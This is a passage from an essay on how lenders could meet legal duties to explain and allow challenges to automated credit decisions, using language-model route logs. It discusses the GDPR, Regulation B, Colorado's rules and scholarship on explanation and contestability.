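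The log doesn't rank the reasons. For traditional scoring systems, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for other applicants. A lender with a language model could similarly replace each item in the file with a typical value and measure how much the margin of "deny" over "approve" falls. Suppose the margin starts at 0.8. It falls to −0.4 with typical debts, 0.3 with a typical payment history, and 0.7 with a typical income. The reductions are 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, so the notice would list debts first and payment history second. If either of two items alone would have been enough for a denial, the lender would have to replace both together.

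A selector can make the notice misleading even if the log is accurate. In the earlier example, where the selector passes on income for men and debts for women, the notice to a rejected woman would cite excessive debts. This describes what the predictor received, but it leaves out her sex, even though the lender would have approved the loan if she were a man.

### Colorado and the grounds for a challenge

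Some states and cities require more than federal law does. New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. Colorado re-enacted its AI statute in May 2026 and will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

Colorado's Department of Law issued an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a comment on the draft and describes the argument in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* (2026). Thornhill argues that an applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that the employer's records showed four months of relevant experience, when the job required twelve, could dispute the record, how the employer applied the criterion, or the inference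 it drew.

A route log has the same defect as the first explanation. It can show that the employment record reached the answer, but not that the model treated twelve months as the minimum. Thornhill also distinguishes the factors behind a system's output from the institution's reasons for acting on it, and calls for records of what human reviewers considered at the time. A log of the model does not include the institution's reasons or what its reviewers considered.

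### A route log against each duty

The table assumes an accurate log that covers every layer.

| Duty | Main sources | What the log contributes | What the lender still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| State which data the decision used | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | The items with a path to the answer | Reruns to find which items mattered, and a record of what the selector read |
| Explain how the process used them | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | The order in which information moved | The criteria, in plain language |
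| Give the principal reasons | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | A list of possible reasons | A ranking by influence |
| Give grounds for a challenge | GDPR Article 22(3), Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Entries to check for errors, and evidence the model left out | Reruns with corrected data, and a reviewer who can change the decision |
| Keep records | AI Act Article 12, Regulation B | A detailed record of one run | The input, the model version and proof that nobody altered the log |

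The log helps most with the first and last duties. It helps less with the second, because a path from debts to the answer doesn't even show whether higher debts helped or hurt the application.

A lender may also have no duty to keep the log for long. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months. A lender could argue that this rule doesn't cover a route log, because the log is produced by the evaluation rather than used in it. In Europe, the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than necessary. A log attached to an applicant's file would probably count as personal data, so the lender would have to justify how long it keeps the log and then delete it. If a complaint arrives after the log is deleted, the authority can no longer replay the original route.

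A company that must explain a decision may never have had the evidence to do so. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that European law increasingly settles who is responsible for a decision without ensuring that the responsible organisation can reconstruct it. A lender that rents a model would need a contract requiring the provider to preserve and supply the routing log.

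### Explanation and justification

Legal scholars disagree about whether technical records are the right starting point. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber, which found that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. In an earlier paper, Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors. They concluded that each area requires different properties and that existing methods fall short, especially in correctness. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts found explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information.

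Górski calls technical explanation a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply and consumers learn nothing they can use. Some courts have made such compliance easier. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the general weights of the factors across all cases, and an Austrian court took a similar view. But a model may give income half the weight overall and still reject a particular applicant because of payment history. A route log avoids this problem because it records an individual decision.

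Górski's main argument would apply to a route log too. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, the reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them to the outcome, but isn't expected to disclose which neurons fired while deciding the case. Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions in the same way, and suggests that language models could draft the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to limit their errors.

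The analogy has a weakness, because a rejected applicant needs to know whether the stated reasons affected the decision as well as whether they support it. A judge's written reasons can support a judgment even if the judge reached it by intuition, because an appeal court can assess the argument itself. But if a model denied a loan because of the postcode, the lender could still write a convincing justification that cites the applicant's debts. This would be the plausible but unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warn about. It would conflict with both the European words "actually applied" and the American requirement to give the factors actually considered. A justification of the kind Górski proposes would therefore need to be checked against the model's behaviour, for example by replay.

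Other researchers think technical explanations can meet legal standards if lawyers and engineers specify those standards properly. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert sorted the AI Act's requirements by features such as who receives the explanation and what it covers. The team then translated them into demands for faithfulness, robustness and limited complexity, marked each as mandatory, desirable or unspecified, and ranked existing methods accordingly. They also distinguish between algorithms that extract information from a model and methods that present it to people. This distinction answers part of Górski's criticism, because nobody has to show an applicant an algorithm's raw output or a route log.

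### What would overturn a decision

A person needs more than an explanation to challenge a decision. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a lender denied the loan because of a short credit history and a high debt-to-income ratio. The applicant still can't tell whether the lender's data were accurate, whether a correction would change the outcome, or whether similar people got loans. The paper proposes a right to test decisions with modified inputs, without access to the model's internals.

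Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define more exactly when an applicant has a case. The lender approves a loan if

$$\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$$

where $\tilde x$ is the data on file, $\hat p$ is the model's estimate of the probability of repayment, and $\tau$ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. With correct data $x$ and the true probability $p$ of repayment given those data, the lender would approve if $p(x)>\tau$. If the two tests give different answers, the decision is wrong by the lender's own standard.

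Common explanation methods rarely establish that a model was wrong about a particular case. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. That is odd, and it suggests that the model makes errors for somewhat similar applicants, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong about this one. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that explanations of this kind, even combined with sensible intuitions, reveal only that there are errors somewhere near the case.

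They identify three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision. One is incorrect data. Suppose the lender requires a 90% probability of repayment, and the model gives 87% because the file lists a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Without that debt, the model gives 93%, and the lender should approve the loan. A route log can show the applicant which entries had a path to the decision, but the model must be rerun to show that the correction changes the result.

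A model's log also doesn't show whether equally good models would have reached a different decision. If the lender could just as well have chosen any of ten models, and six of them would have approved the loan, the denial depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model.

The third is relevant evidence that the model didn't consider. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, for the best possible predictors, adding evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. They mean facts the lender never collected, but a sparse model can also skip evidence in the file. If the selector left out the part of the bank letter showing the applicant's savings, and no indirect path led from it to the answer, the applicant could argue that the decision ignored those savings. Evidence of such omissions may be the most useful thing in a route log for an applicant, since an ordinary model's log would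 show that it read everything.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to much of this evidence, because without it they could not use their right to contest a decision. Lenders would object to the cost of maintaining several models and to the risk of revealing how their systems work. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether a lender should automate a decision if it can't adequately support challenges to it. Their account assumes that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, though they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial.

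Whether applicants could use such evidence on their own is also disputed. An influential 2017 paper argued that showing people how different data would change a result helps them contest decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far this holds, and cites the objection that interpreting such explanations takes statistical and specialist knowledge that most people lack. This objection applies more strongly to a list of connections, so in practice a supervisor or an expert would have to read the log for the applicant.
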